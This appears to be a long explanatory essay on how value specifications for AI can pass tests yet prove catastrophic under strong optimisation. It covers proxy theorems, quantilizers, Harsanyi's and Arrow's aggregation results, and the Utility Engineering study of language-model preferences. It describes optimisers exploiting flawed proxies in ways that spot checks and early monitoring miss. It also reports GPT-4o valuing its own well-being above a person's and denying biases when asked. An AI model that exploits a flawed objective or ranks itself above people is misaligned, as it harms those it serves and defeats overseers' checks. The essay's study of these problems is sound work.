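Cross and colleagues prove their results for every optimiser that meets three weak conditions: with no power, it leaves the initial distribution unchanged; more power never lowers the expected value of g; and unlimited power moves all the probability to states where g is close to its maximum. They call g catastrophic for f if every such optimiser lowers expected human value to the minimum of f whenever the initial distribution gives every state a positive probability.

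Theorem 4.1 covers the case in which people regard no state as perfect, so f(x) < 1 for every x, and f is not the same everywhere. A catastrophic proxy then exists if and only if

β ≥ 1/|X|

where |X| is the number of states. The proof is short. If β is smaller than 1/|X|, the condition does not allow even one disagreement, so g has to equal f. If β is at least 1/|X|, take the state people like least and raise its score to 1. It is now the only state with the top score, and every optimiser ends up there. At the junction this requires β to be at least 1/4.

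Theorem 4.2 allows for perfect states. If f takes at least three different values, a catastrophic proxy exists if and only if

β ≥ (m + 1)/|X|

where m is the number of states with f(x) = 1. A catastrophic proxy has to lower the score of every perfect state, since otherwise some optimiser could settle on one of them, and it also has to overrate a bad state. If people scored "both straight" at 1, a catastrophic proxy would need two errors among the four states.

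Suppose "both straight" is perfect and g has only the one error, so that the crash and the perfect state both score 1. Then g no longer counts as catastrophic, because an optimiser might choose the perfect state every time. But a Boltzmann optimiser that starts with equal probabilities ends up dividing its probability evenly between the two states, so half the trips through the junction end in a crash.

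Counting disagreements also requires f and g to share a scale. Halving every score in f is a harmless rescaling, but it changes three of the junction's four scores. The finite model therefore assumes that 0 and 1 mean the same to the people and the agent.

### Why spot checks miss it

It is easy to check all the states when there are only four. A junction with 20 two-way switches has 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 states, and Theorem 4.1 then requires β to be below about one in a million. If exactly one state has the wrong score, 10,000 random checks will find it with a probability of 10,000/1,048,576, or less than 1 per cent. Even if 300 states were wrong, 10,000 checks would miss them all about 6 per cent of the time.

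Watching the agent at work may not help either, if it is not yet very powerful. Suppose that half of the million states are worth 0.9 and half 0.4, and that g is right about all of them except a single crash, which it scores at 1. From a uniform start, the Boltzmann optimiser gives these results:

| Power k | 0 | 10 | 50 | 100 | 150 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected human value | 0.65 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.12 | 0.001 |

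Expected human value fell from the start at the small junction, but here it rises first. The one bad state starts with a probability of less than one in a million, and its small advantage makes up for that only at high power. An engineer who tested the agent up to a power of 50 would see steady improvement and no reason to stop. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes this as a general pattern in which the different ways that selecting for a proxy goes wrong tend to appear at successively higher levels of optimisation.

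A better check is to find the state that g scores highest and inspect it. At the junction, this would be enough to reveal the error, just as reading the output was with GPT-2. But in a large world, finding that state is the search the agent is built to do, so the check may not be possible until the agent is already powerful. Whoever inspects the state must also understand it, which is easier with colliding trains than with an economic policy whose effects take thirty years to appear.

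### A continuous world

Real quantities such as positions and temperatures vary continuously, so the paper's second model represents the world as a cube, X = [0,1]ⁿ, with n degrees of freedom. Both value functions, f and g, must be continuous and must reach 0 and 1 somewhere. The test now allows small differences, requiring only that f and g differ by more than α with probability less than β, for points drawn from some sampling distribution with a probability density.

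Theorem 5.1 states that a catastrophic proxy exists for every such f and for all α and β between 0 and 1, however small. One such proxy is f with its extreme values trimmed by less than α and two narrow spikes added. The first spike rises to 1 at a point b where f is 0. The second drops to 0 at some other point, which keeps the function's range correct. Outside the spikes, the proxy differs from f by less than α, and the spikes can be made so thin that random sampling almost never lands in them. Only b has the top score, and all the probability eventually gathers around it.

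The density requirement matters because it prevents the tester from putting a positive share of the samples on a single point. If f has only one worst point and the tester runs every test there, no proxy that passes can be fully catastrophic, but proxies that bring human value arbitrarily close to zero still pass.

The theorem allows arbitrarily steep spikes, but real value functions may not jump from worst to best over a tiny distance. Limiting steepness makes the error easier to find by sampling in one dimension, but it can still be almost impossible to find in 20. Suppose neither function can change by more than 10 per unit of distance and α is 0.1. In one dimension, any proxy that scores 1 at a point worth 0 must differ from f by more than α for at least 0.045 on one side of that point, so uniform sampling would land in the region of disagreement at least 4.5 per cent of the time. In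 20 dimensions, that region can be a ball of radius 0.045, which fills less than one part in 10²⁷ of the cube.

### Leaving something out, or weighing it wrongly

So far the error has been an arbitrary exception, but specifications more often go wrong by omitting something people care about. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) studied a world described by L attributes, each of which people want more of. A resource constraint forces trade-offs between the attributes, and the agent's objective includes only some of the attributes.

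Their example is a recommendation system whose designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. True utility is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. The designers put only revenue and engagement into the objective, because the other two are harder to measure. Suppose the system starts with 1 each for revenue and engagement and 7 each for diversity and well-being, a total of 16. As it shifts resources towards revenue and engagement, the total rises to 20, when all four equal 5. After that, the objective keeps rising but the total falls. If no attribute can drop below 0, the system ends with about 7.1 each for revenue and engagement and 0 for the other two, a total of 14.1.

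Under Theorem 1 in their paper, if the process settles down, every attribute missing from the objective ends at its lowest possible level. The example shows that this need not be terrible, but Theorem 2 gives conditions under which it is. For any level of utility u, the feasible states worth at least u must form a compact set, which loosely means that moving the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. At least one omitted attribute must also be able to fall low enough. Optimising any increasing objective that omits an attribute will then eventually push utility below any chosen u. If the set is not compact for some u, this guarantee fails for some objectives.

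The problem becomes manageable if people can revise the objective as they go. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that each step improves matters if the agent wastes no resources, it changes the world slowly compared with how often people intervene, and the objective always names the attributes that matter most at that moment. The last condition requires someone to know at every step which attributes those are.

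In a review that Cross and colleagues summarise, Neth (2026) found this work insightful but thought it considered too narrow a class of errors. An objective might mention everything people care about and still be simpler than their real values. Cross and colleagues take up the suggestion with what they call a tradeoff proxy, which increases with every attribute that people value but may weigh them differently. Their Theorem 6.1 applies when the set of feasible attribute levels is bounded. It states that some tradeoff proxy drives human value to η or below if and only if the Pareto frontier contains a point worth η or less. (On the Pareto frontier, nobody can raise one attribute without lowering another.)

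Suppose a restaurant agent's value function increases with customer satisfaction, a, and the number of meals served, b, where neither is below 0 and a² + b² is at most 1. If the owners' values are 2a + b, the best point is worth about 2.24 to them. An agent that maximised a + 2b would reach a point worth about 1.79, a loss the owners might not notice. But other increasing functions lead to a point worth only 1, with a = 0 and b = 1, where the agent serves as many meals as it can and customer satisfaction is zero.

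No tradeoff proxy can do worse than that here, even though the worst state in the region, with no meals and no satisfaction, is worth 0. Naming every attribute therefore gives some protection. Full catastrophe requires an oddly shaped region, such as a tilted rhombus, containing a point that is neither better nor worse than any other point on all attributes. Cross and colleagues concede that this is "not terribly natural".

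### Would training produce such a function?

These theorems show that bad proxies exist, but they don't show that training would produce one. A reader could reasonably object that a function with one absurd spike at the worst possible place is contrived. Cross and colleagues themselves say that they expect the most natural proxies to be well aligned if the test is strict, and that their results give no probability of disaster.

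Calculating a probability requires knowing how likely training is to produce each function. The paper suggests starting with a bias towards simple functions, but then the answer depends on the programming language used to measure simplicity, as it did for Armstrong and Mindermann. Picking out one arbitrary state among 1,048,576 takes 20 bits, which makes such an exception look complex. But the crash could be the state with every switch set to turn, which has a much shorter description.

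Suppose training wrongly gives the top score to one state in 100,000, at random rather than by anyone's design. On the large junction, about ten states would have that score, and a powerful optimiser would end up in one of them. Because the errors are random, those ten states are on average as good as any others. In the example where half the states are worth 0.9 and half 0.4, expected human value would be about 0.65, which is a real loss compared with 0.9 but not a catastrophe. The likely damage therefore depends on what a typical state is worth. It would be severe on a real railway, where most random settings of 20 switches might well cause a collision.

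Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, make an argument of this kind about very capable agents by comparing two sorts of ignorance. A robot controlled by an untrained network will probably fall over and lie there. A superintelligent robot that pursues a random reward function will rearrange the world to increase its reward, and hardly any of the possible rearrangements would be tolerable for people.

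Their Theorem 1 then asks how much information about people's true rewards a safe proxy has to contain. Let v be the level of true reward below which the result counts as catastrophic. Let w be slightly more than the expected true reward from pursuing a random objective (to be exact, the mean plus half the standard deviation). Let a be the highest chance, over all outcomes, that a capable agent could bring about a given outcome, averaged over the environments it might face. A proxy that achieves at least v on average must carry at least

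(1/a) · [v·log₂(v/w) + (1 − v)·log₂((1 − v)/(1 − w))]

bits of information about the true rewards. This does not rely on a specially constructed spike. Every proxy with too little information fails on average, however the designers obtained it.

The size of the bound depends heavily on the values chosen. With v = 0.5, w = 0.01 and a = 0.000001, it is about 2.3 million bits, or less than 300 kilobytes, which is no obstacle. Marklund and colleagues consider far larger figures. In their example of a coding agent, describing a single outcome might take terabytes, and a safe proxy would have to cover millions or billions of outcomes in case the first ones were unattainable.

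The theorem also assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are statistically independent, so learning about one outcome teaches the agent nothing about any other. Training works only because rewards are not independent in this way. A second theorem assumes that the agent generalises perfectly within groups of similar outcomes but not at all between groups, and Marklund and colleagues leave more realistic cases to later work. They also note that most known examples of systems exploiting a flawed reward have been harmless.

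In the proofs, a proxy is "coherent" if its score for each outcome equals the average true reward of that outcome, given everything the proxy conveys. Forecasters would call such scores calibrated. This property is unrelated to the axioms of expected utility, and it isn't a structural check because it depends on the true rewards. Calibration doesn't remove the problem, because the bound also applies to calibrated proxies.

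The objection therefore works against anyone who uses the fragility theorems to predict disaster. It is weaker when the question is whether a test can certify a value function as safe, because certification has to rule out the bad cases, and agreement on all but one state in a million does not rule them out.

### Quantilizers

If nobody can be sure of finding the error, another approach is to limit its effects. Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed one such design, called a quantilizer. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) introduces it with the example of an agent that is told to make money on the stock market and disregards whether it causes a crash.

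A quantilizer starts from a base distribution over actions that people consider reasonably safe, such as the actions a human might take. It ranks the actions by the proxy and picks at random from the top fraction q of the distribution, so with q = 0.01 it picks from the best 1 per cent. This raises no action's probability by more than a factor of 1/q. For any measure of harm that is never negative, the expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times that of the base distribution, even if the designers have no idea what the harm is.

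On the large junction, where one of the 1,048,576 states is a crash, a quantilizer with a uniform base distribution and q = 0.01 causes the crash with a probability of about one in 10,500. The Boltzmann optimiser with a power of 200 causes it almost every time. The quantilizer keeps expected human value at about 0.90 without anyone having to find the wrong score. *Embedded Agency* compares this to picking an apple at random from a large heap with one rotten apple. The method is useless on the small junction because the crash already makes up a quarter of the base distribution, so a quantilizer with q = 0.25 would choose it every time.

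Taylor also proved, as *when to use quantilization* explains, that no other method achieves a higher expected proxy score than this design under the same cap on how far the probability of any action may rise above its base level. Marklund and colleagues have a related result for a softer limit, which they call Goldilocks' Law. However little information a proxy is allowed to carry, some proxy and some positive amount of optimisation together do better than acting blindly, as long as some of the best blind policies can turn out better than others. But this, too, is an existence result, and on the small junction the proxy in the table makes things worse at every power above zero.

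The guarantee depends on having a trustworthy base distribution, and *Embedded Agency* asks where one would come from. Records of what human signallers do are one candidate. If the signallers set both trains to turn once in a billion times, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 does so at most once in ten million. It also never uses a setting that no signaller uses, so it cannot discover a better way to run the junction.

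Repetition also weakens the guarantee. A risk of one in 10,500 per decision grows to about 61 per cent over 10,000 independent decisions. A larger q would reduce the risk but make the agent less useful. Tom Everitt and colleagues, who used a quantilising agent in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), left open how an agent might adjust its own threshold. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) expresses doubt about the whole approach of optimising less strongly, because it restricts the agent's planning everywhere, including the many places where the proxy is right, and the loss of performance is unlikely to be worth it.

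## Axioms for adding up people's welfare

The restaurant agent's value function covered everything the owners cared about, but it could still give meals too much weight relative to satisfaction. A specification can make the same mistake when it weighs one person's interests against another's. Any hospital or government needs a rule for combining the interests of the many people it serves. Coherence and invariance narrow the possible rules but don't determine how much each person counts.

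Economists once treated social welfare as the sum of everyone's utility. Critics attacked the assumption that anyone could measure utility and compare it between people, and Abram Bergson proposed replacing the sum with whatever function of social conditions matched a person's ethical judgements. John Harsanyi's *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955) showed that social welfare as a sum of individual utilities can be derived from a few axioms.

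### Harsanyi's theorem

Harsanyi assumed that each person's preferences over lotteries are coherent, so that a utility function represents them, and that society's preferences are coherent too. "Society" here means anyone who ranks options on behalf of the whole group, such as a hospital's ethics committee. He added one condition to connect the two, which economists call Pareto Indifference: if every person is indifferent between two lotteries, so is society. It follows that society's utility function has the form

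W = a₁U₁ + a₂U₂ + … + aₙUₙ + b

where Uᵢ is person i's utility function, the weights aᵢ are constants, and b makes no difference to the ranking.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, give a plain proof, and a version for two patients takes only a few lines. Suppose Ann's and Ben's utilities each run from 0 to 1. Write S(a, b) for society's utility when Ann has a and Ben has b, and set S(0, 0) to 0. Now compare two lotteries:

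- an even chance of (a, b) or (0, 0), so that Ann and Ben do well together or badly together
- an even chance of (a, 0) or (0, b), so that exactly one of them does well

Ann has an even chance of a or 0 in both lotteries, so she is indifferent between them. Ben is indifferent for the same reason, and Pareto Indifference then makes society indifferent too. Since society values a lottery at its expected utility, half of S(a, b) equals half of S(a, 0) plus half of S(0, b). Therefore

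S(a, b) = S(a, 0) + S(0, b)

Each term must also be proportional to the patient's utility. If Ben's utility stays at 0, Ann is indifferent between a utility of 0.6 for certain and a 60 per cent chance of 1 with 0 otherwise. Society is therefore indifferent too, so S(0.6, 0) = 0.6 × S(1, 0). The same reasoning applies to Ben, so S(a, b) = a·S(1, 0) + b·S(0, 1).

The weights are therefore S(1, 0) and S(0, 1). Each measures how good society thinks it is for one patient to do as well as possible while the other does as badly as possible, a judgement the axioms don't supply.

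People who care about equality can object to the first step of the proof. If a and b are equal, Ann and Ben always end up equally well off in the first lottery and never in the second, yet society has to be indifferent between the two. Peter Diamond objected in 1967 to the independence axiom. Suppose a hospital has one kidney and two patients, Ann and Ben, who need it equally. If giving it to Ann is as good as giving it to Ben, independence implies that tossing a coin is exactly as good as either, but many people would rather toss the coin because it gives both patients a chance. Greaves (2017), in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, counts both objections among the reasons for doubting Harsanyi's assumptions. For anyone whose target values include equality or fair chances, a specification that satisfies the axioms is wrong, much as it was for people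 who stand by both of their Allais choices.

### The signs of the weights

Suppose the hospital has to choose between two policies for Ann, Ben and a third patient, Cleo. Under policy X, it pays for a rare treatment that cures Ann. Under policy Y, it spends the money on Ben and Cleo.

| Policy | Ann | Ben | Cleo |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Y | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

With equal weights, Y ranks above X by 1.6 to 1.4. If Ann has a weight of 1 and the others 0, X ranks above Y by 1 to 0.2. Both rankings are coherent and satisfy Pareto Indifference. So does a ranking with all-negative weights, which favors making everyone worse off, because it still ranks two options equally whenever every person is indifferent between them.

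Stronger Pareto conditions restrict the signs of the weights. Pivato sets out two in *Weymark's Statement of Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem*. Semistrong Pareto requires society to rank one lottery at least as high as another whenever everyone does, so no weight can be negative. Strong Pareto also requires society to prefer the first lottery if at least one of those people prefers it, so every weight must be positive.

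| Weights for Ann, Ben, Cleo | X | Y | Strongest condition satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1.4 | 1.6 | Strong Pareto |
| 1, 0.7, 0.7 | 1.28 | 1.18 | Strong Pareto |
| 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 0.2 | Semistrong Pareto |
| −1, −1, −1 | −1.4 | −1.6 | Pareto Indifference |

If Ben and Cleo have equal weights, the hospital chooses Y only when each of their weights is more than 0.8 times Ann's. Strong Pareto therefore allows either decision.

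Sometimes the weights can't even be worked out from the ranking. Ben fares as well as Cleo under both X and Y. If this were true of every option, weights of 1, 2, 0 would give the same ranking as 1, 1, 1, and nobody could tell from the ranking that the hospital was ignoring Cleo. The error would show only when a new policy treated Ben and Cleo differently. Theorists exclude such cases with a condition called Independent Prospects, which requires that for each person there are two lotteries such that she prefers one to the other and everyone else is indifferent between them. The weights are then unique apart from a common factor.

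The stronger Pareto conditions can reject a complete reversal, which the four structural checks could not. The negative of the plain sum is coherent and treats the three patients alike, but it ranks an outcome higher when it is worse for all of them, so it violates Strong Pareto. To discover this, someone has to compare the hospital's ranking with what Ann, Ben and Cleo want, because the form of W doesn't contain that information.

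The comparison is reliable only if the record of what people want is accurate. If the hospital's software had stored every patient's utility with the sign reversed, Strong Pareto would require it to prefer deaths to cures. Even accurate records can mislead. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* gives the example of two men who both prefer to fight a duel because each overestimates his chance of winning. Their agreement depends on conflicting beliefs about who will win, so it is poor evidence that the duel is a good idea.

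### Equal weights in unequal units

The obvious way to set the weights is to apply the name-swapping check, which economists call anonymity. It ruled out counting Ann's health double, and it likewise rules out giving the three patients different weights. D'Aspremont and Mongin (2008), in *A Welfarist Version of Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*, prove that anonymity, independence and a strict Pareto condition together leave only the plain sum, which would seem to settle the matter in favour of Y.

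But Ann's preferences determine her utility function only up to a positive linear transformation, so the hospital can multiply her utilities by ten without violating coherence. Policy X then gives the patients 10, 0.2 and 0.2, and policy Y gives them 2, 0.7 and 0.7. X now has the higher total, 10.4 to 3.4, although the weights are still equal and Ann's preferences haven't changed. Anonymity makes a unit of Ann's utility count as much as a unit of Ben's, but it doesn't establish that the two units represent the same amount of welfare.

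Checking for invariance under rescaling doesn't help here either. D'Aspremont and Mongin prove that, for an observer who ranks outcomes only by the utilities people get, the ranking satisfies independence if and only if it stays the same under two changes: multiplying everyone's utility by the same positive number, and adding any constant to each person's utility. A coherent specification of this kind therefore passes the check automatically, even though the problem comes from multiplying Ann's utility alone.

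A stricter check could also require the ranking to stay the same when each person's utility is multiplied by a different positive number. This would exclude every weighted sum in which two or more people count, including the plain sum, because multiplying one person's utility by a large enough number always reverses some comparison. It would still allow the weights 1, 0, 0, under which only Ann counts, because multiplying her utility by a positive number never changes the order in which she ranks things.

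So the hospital needs a way to compare utility between people, and the patients' separate preferences don't provide one. It could give each patient's preferred policy a 1 and the other policy a 0. X would then score 1, 0, 0 and Y would score 0, 1, 1, so Y would win by two votes to one. But the result would be the same if Ann's life depended on the decision and Ben and Cleo stood to lose only an afternoon. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey showed that a vote maximises total utility if each person's vote is weighted in proportion to her stake, the difference in utility between her two options. With the original numbers, the stakes are 0.8 for Ann and 0.5 for each of the others, so Y wins. With the rescaled numbers, Ann's stake is 8, so X wins.

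In another of Harsanyi's arguments for equal weights, a rational and sympathetic observer ranks the policies without knowing which patient she will be. She has a one in three chance of being each patient, so she expects about 0.47 from X and 0.53 from Y. But she still has to judge how being Ann and cured compares with being Ben and slightly better, which is the same comparison as before. Harsanyi thought that a rational and impartial person must act as if she could make this comparison, even when the facts are insufficient.

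### Dictators

Kenneth Arrow, who also argued for bounded utility, saw no sense in adding one person's utility to another's. He asked instead for a rule that turns everyone's rankings into a social ranking, and he imposed five conditions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) sets out:

- Unrestricted domain: the rule works for any combination of individual rankings.
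- Social ordering: the result is complete and transitive.
- Weak Pareto: if everyone strictly prefers one option to another, so does society.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the social ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two.
- Non-dictatorship: there is nobody whose strict preferences society always shares.

Arrow proved that no rule satisfies all five conditions when there are more than two options. A rule that copies Ann's ranking satisfies the first four and fails only the fifth, which forbids dictatorship. It always gives a result because she always has a ranking, and the result is complete and transitive because hers is. If everyone prefers one option to another, Ann does too, so the rule ranks it higher. The rule's ranking of any two options depends only on how she ranks those two.

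A rule that always adopts the opposite of Ann's ranking satisfies every condition except weak Pareto. So does a rule that imposes one fixed ranking whatever anyone wants. As with the negative weights, someone can detect the fault in these rules only by comparing the result with people's wishes.

The non-dictatorship condition can also reject a good rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a committee of three that decides by majority vote. One member, Zelig, has no opinions of his own and adopts those of whoever sits next to him. He is therefore always in the majority, which makes him a dictator by Arrow's definition, although he has no influence over anyone.

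Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that Arrow's impossibility result still holds when utilities replace rankings, as long as nobody can compare the utilities of different people.

### Patients missing from the list

Suppose the hospital settles on a common unit, keeps the original numbers and gives everyone equal weight, but leaves Cleo out. X now wins by 1.2 to 0.9. Anonymity doesn't reveal the omission, because it only covers swaps between people on the list.

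Pareto Indifference makes the omission worse. Ann and Ben are indifferent to a policy that affects only Cleo, so the condition requires the hospital to be indifferent too. The theorem takes the set of people as given, and Greaves explicitly assumes a fixed population and sets aside the question of who belongs in it. If a hospital forgot the patients on its waiting list, its specification would not reveal the omission.

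### Does the sum measure welfare?

Even if the list includes everyone and their utilities share a common unit, it isn't clear what the hospital is adding up. The utilities in the theorem come from preferences between lotteries. Sen and the economist John Weymark objected that these numbers need not measure well-being, so their sum need not be the total well-being that utilitarians want to maximise.

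Suppose the hospital had a separate way to measure well-being and found that each patient's utility was its square root. The well-being behind the example would then be the squares of the original numbers:

| Policy | Ann | Ben | Cleo | Total well-being | Total utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 1.08 | 1.4 |
| Y | 0.04 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 1.02 | 1.6 |

A utilitarian should choose X, but the sum in Harsanyi's theorem favours Y. Adding up square roots gives more weight to gains for people who are badly off, which philosophers call prioritarianism. The square root also describes people who avoid risks to their own well-being, as it does for risks to money. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk think that if the objection stands, this link between risk and inequality is the theorem's main lesson. Under Harsanyi's axioms, being neutral about risks to well-being leads to utilitarianism,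 and being averse to them leads to prioritarianism.

A utilitarian hospital would then have to break one of the axioms. Suppose it can give each of three patients a guaranteed well-being of 0.3, or toss a single coin that gives all three either 1 or 0. Each patient prefers the guaranteed 0.3, because its square root is about 0.55, while the expected square root under the gamble is 0.5. But expected total well-being is higher with the coin, at 1.5 rather than 0.9. If total well-being is the target, a specification that satisfies all the Pareto conditions is the wrong one.

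Harsanyi saw no real difference between the two totals. In a passage Greaves quotes, he complained that Sen would have people add up these utilities like good utilitarians but refuse to call them welfare, and he called this a "rather elaborate and cumbersome camouflage operation". This is a reply to someone who agrees to maximise the sum and disputes only its name, but not to someone who would choose X.

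Later defenders added a premise. According to one candidate, Bernoulli's Hypothesis, one prospect is at least as good for a person as another exactly when its expected well-being is at least as high. Utility is then a linear function of well-being, which rules out the square-root case. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk concede that the hypothesis looks implausible at first, since it implies that an even chance of doubling or losing all your well-being is as good as keeping what you have. They suggest defending it indirectly, on the grounds that Harsanyi's axioms and impartiality together require everyone to have the same attitude to risk, and that neutrality is the natural candidate because it favours neither caution nor daring.

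Fleurbaey and Mongin (2016) assume instead that the utilitarian ranking of riskless options extends to a ranking of lotteries that meets the theorem's conditions. The theorem then yields a weighted sum of well-being. But the assumption fails in the square-root case, where the only rankings that meet the conditions add up square roots, so a critic who takes that case seriously has no reason to accept the assumption.

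Greaves questions whether any separate measure of well-being existed for Harsanyi to miss. She compares the dispute to asking whether one cubic box is "twice as big" as another. People can agree on which box is bigger without settling whether "twice" refers to its width, the area of a face or its volume. She thinks the early utilitarians' talk of well-being was unsettled in the same way, and that Harsanyi was entitled to make it precise by using preferences between lotteries. However, she accepts that this supports only a weighted sum, because different people's preferences provide no common unit. Weymark (2005), in *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, considers a related defence by John Broome and Mathias Risse. He grants that they identified a feature of expected utility theory that he and Sen had overlooked, but finds their defence inadequate on normative grounds.

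If Greaves is right, the hospital has to choose a measure, and its choice can determine whether it picks X or Y. Health economists use several measures. In the time trade-off method, if four years of illness are as good as one year of health, a year of illness scores 0.25. The hospital got a similar score, 0.3, using gambles between cure and death, but the two methods' scores can differ more widely, and each method makes its own assumption. The time trade-off assumes that the value of a life is the sum of the values of its years, so it can't account for the possibility that a tenth year of illness might be harder to bear than the first.

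## Language model preferences that survive rewording

Nobody writes into a language model how much each person's life counts, but its answers can imply such weights. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues put thousands of questions to each of 23 models and worked out a utility function from each model's answers. The functions fitted the larger models' answers well, and rewording the questions barely changed the results in the two models they examined most closely. The results also implied that OpenAI's GPT-4o valued one Japanese life about as much as ten American ones.

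### Forced choices and a fitted utility

The researchers wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, ranging from receiving a kayak to an asteroid strike that devastates the Earth. They showed a model two descriptions at a time, asked which "implied state of the world" it would prefer, and told it to answer only A or B. They asked about each pair 20 times, ten in each order. If the model picked one outcome in 18 of the 20 answers, they recorded a 90 per cent preference for it.

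With 500 outcomes there are 124,750 possible pairs. Mazeika and colleagues used 8,965 of them to estimate the utilities, concentrating on outcomes that seemed close in value or had rarely come up. They then fitted a random utility model, which allows for inconsistent answers by letting the utility of an outcome vary from one answer to the next. The utility of outcome x follows a bell curve with mean μ(x) and variance σ²(x), so that

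P(x preferred to y) = Φ( [μ(x) − μ(y)] / √[σ²(x) + σ²(y)] )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. It turns a difference of zero into 50 per cent and a large positive difference into nearly 100 per cent. If the two means differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, for example, the model should pick x about 84 per cent of the time. The fitting procedure looks for the 500 means and 500 variances that best reproduce the answers.

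A good fit isn't guaranteed, because no ranking can predict random answers. On pairs left out of the fitting, the utilities predicted GPT-4o's preferred option 92.0 per cent of the time, compared with 50.3 per cent for a simulated model that chose at random. Accuracy was higher for more capable models, with a correlation of 0.76 between accuracy and scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. The largest models had preference cycles (preferring A to B, B to C and C to A) in fewer than 1 per cent of the triples sampled. More capable models also valued lotteries closer to their expected utility.

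As a rough test of completeness, the researchers measured how decisive a model was, averaged over all pairs. This measure penalizes ties, even though completeness allows them. A model that gave equal value to ten Americans and ten Japanese people would split its answers evenly between them and get the lowest possible decisiveness score on that question.

### What rewording left unchanged

To check that the utilities did not depend on the wording, Mazeika and colleagues repeated the procedure on GPT-4o and its smaller sibling, GPT-4o-mini, with these variations:

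| What they changed | Versions they tried |
|---|---|
| Language | English, Arabic, Chinese, French, Korean, Russian, Spanish |
| Surface form | capitals, punctuation, spacing, typing errors |
| Phrasing of the question | "Which option do you prefer?", "Which of these choices would you select?" and others |
| Names of the options | A and B, Red and Blue, Alpha and Beta, 1 and 2, and others |
| Context | the question alone, or after long records of software repairs |

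The utilities from the different versions correlated strongly with one another, and far more strongly than they did with random numbers.

The order of the options sometimes mattered. Asked to choose between $3,000 and a car, GPT-4o answered A whichever option was listed first. Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as the model's way of expressing indifference when forced to choose. They point out that it consistently took the money when they raised the sum to $10,000, and the car when they lowered it to $1,000. Averaging over both orders turns "always A" into an even split, and it also made the utilities fit better across many models. This is a reasonable defence, but averaging removes one kind of inconsistency before the rest is measured. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026), a paper on how a model's preferences change with the setting it is used in, notes that the fitting treats any remaining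 inconsistency as random variation.

### Exchange rates between lives

To compare lives, the researchers used outcomes in which different numbers of people from different groups are saved from a terminal illness. For each group X, they fitted a curve to the utility of saving N people:

U(N) = a·ln N + b

Two groups can have different values of a and b. The exchange rate between them is the ratio of the numbers of people saved at which their utilities are equal. If a is the same for both, the rate is e^(d/a), where d is the difference between their values of b. At a rate of ten, switching from the less valued group to the more valued one adds as much utility as saving ten times as many people.

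For GPT-4o, Mazeika and colleagues report that:

- about ten American lives were worth one Japanese life
- about ten Christian lives were worth one atheist life
- American lives ranked well below Chinese lives, which ranked below Pakistani lives
- the model's own well-being counted for more than that of a middle-class American, and the well-being of other AI systems counted for more than that of some people

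They call these results "morally concerning biases", and note that the same model may deny any such preference if someone asks it directly.

Under the formula, a high rate can come from strong favouritism or from mild favouritism combined with little sensitivity to the number of people saved. If d is 0.23, for example, the rate is about 1.3 when a is 1 and about 10 when a is 0.1. The model has the same slight preference for one group in both cases, but in the second it hardly responds to how many people are saved. A hospital would want to avoid both, but would need to correct them differently.

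### The same scores for the opposite values

Suppose another model always gives the opposite answer to GPT-4o. It would presumably prefer an asteroid strike to a fall in global poverty. The utilities fitted to its answers are GPT-4o's with the signs reversed, and like the hospital's reversed function, they get the same scores as the originals on every test. They also predict 92.0 per cent of the model's preferences, because the predictions and the answers are both reversed. Its utilities in Arabic and English correlate as strongly as GPT-4o's, because reversing both lists leaves their correlation unchanged.

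These scores measure how well a model's answers fit together, so they could not show what was wrong with the exchange rates. A model that valued all lives equally could score as well as GPT-4o or worse. Mazeika and colleagues objected to the rates because they believe a person's nationality or religion should not affect the value of saving that person's life. Most readers will agree, but this standard came from the researchers, not from the utility function.

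A swapping check like the one for Ann and Ben would have caught the problem, because exchanging "American" and "Japanese" in every outcome changes GPT-4o's ranking. But someone has to decide which swaps should make no difference. Exchanging "$10" and "$500,000" also changes the ranking, which is acceptable. Anyone who decides that nationality should make no difference but money may has already specified part of the target values.

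### Correcting the utilities with simulated citizens

The researchers also tried to change a model's values to match those of a simulated citizens' assembly, reasoning that a representative group of people would give balanced answers. For each question, they took six profiles from United States census data, with details such as age, occupation and income, and assigned each one to the Democrats or the Republicans. The language model Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct then answered as each of the six, and the share of votes for each option became the target.

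They trained a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on 10,196 of these questions and tested it on another 2,550. Its agreement with the assembly's majority rose from 73.2 to 90.6 per cent, and its political bias visibly declined. When it answered open questions, it named the option with the highest fitted utility 30.0 per cent of the time, down from 36.6 per cent, so the training mostly preserved the link between its utilities and its other answers.

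The experiment shows that training can move a model's preferences towards a chosen target. It is weaker evidence that the preferences improved, because a language model supplied the target. If Llama-3.3-70B has a mistaken idea of what a retired nurse in Ohio would choose, the smaller model learns the mistake and its score goes up. Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge that they used language models in place of people and describe the work as a proof of concept.

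### Reliability and validity

Psychologists who design tests call a test reliable if it gives the same answer each time, and valid if it measures what it is meant to measure. For example, a test that judged intelligence by head size could be reliable, because a good tape measure gives consistent results, but it would not be valid.

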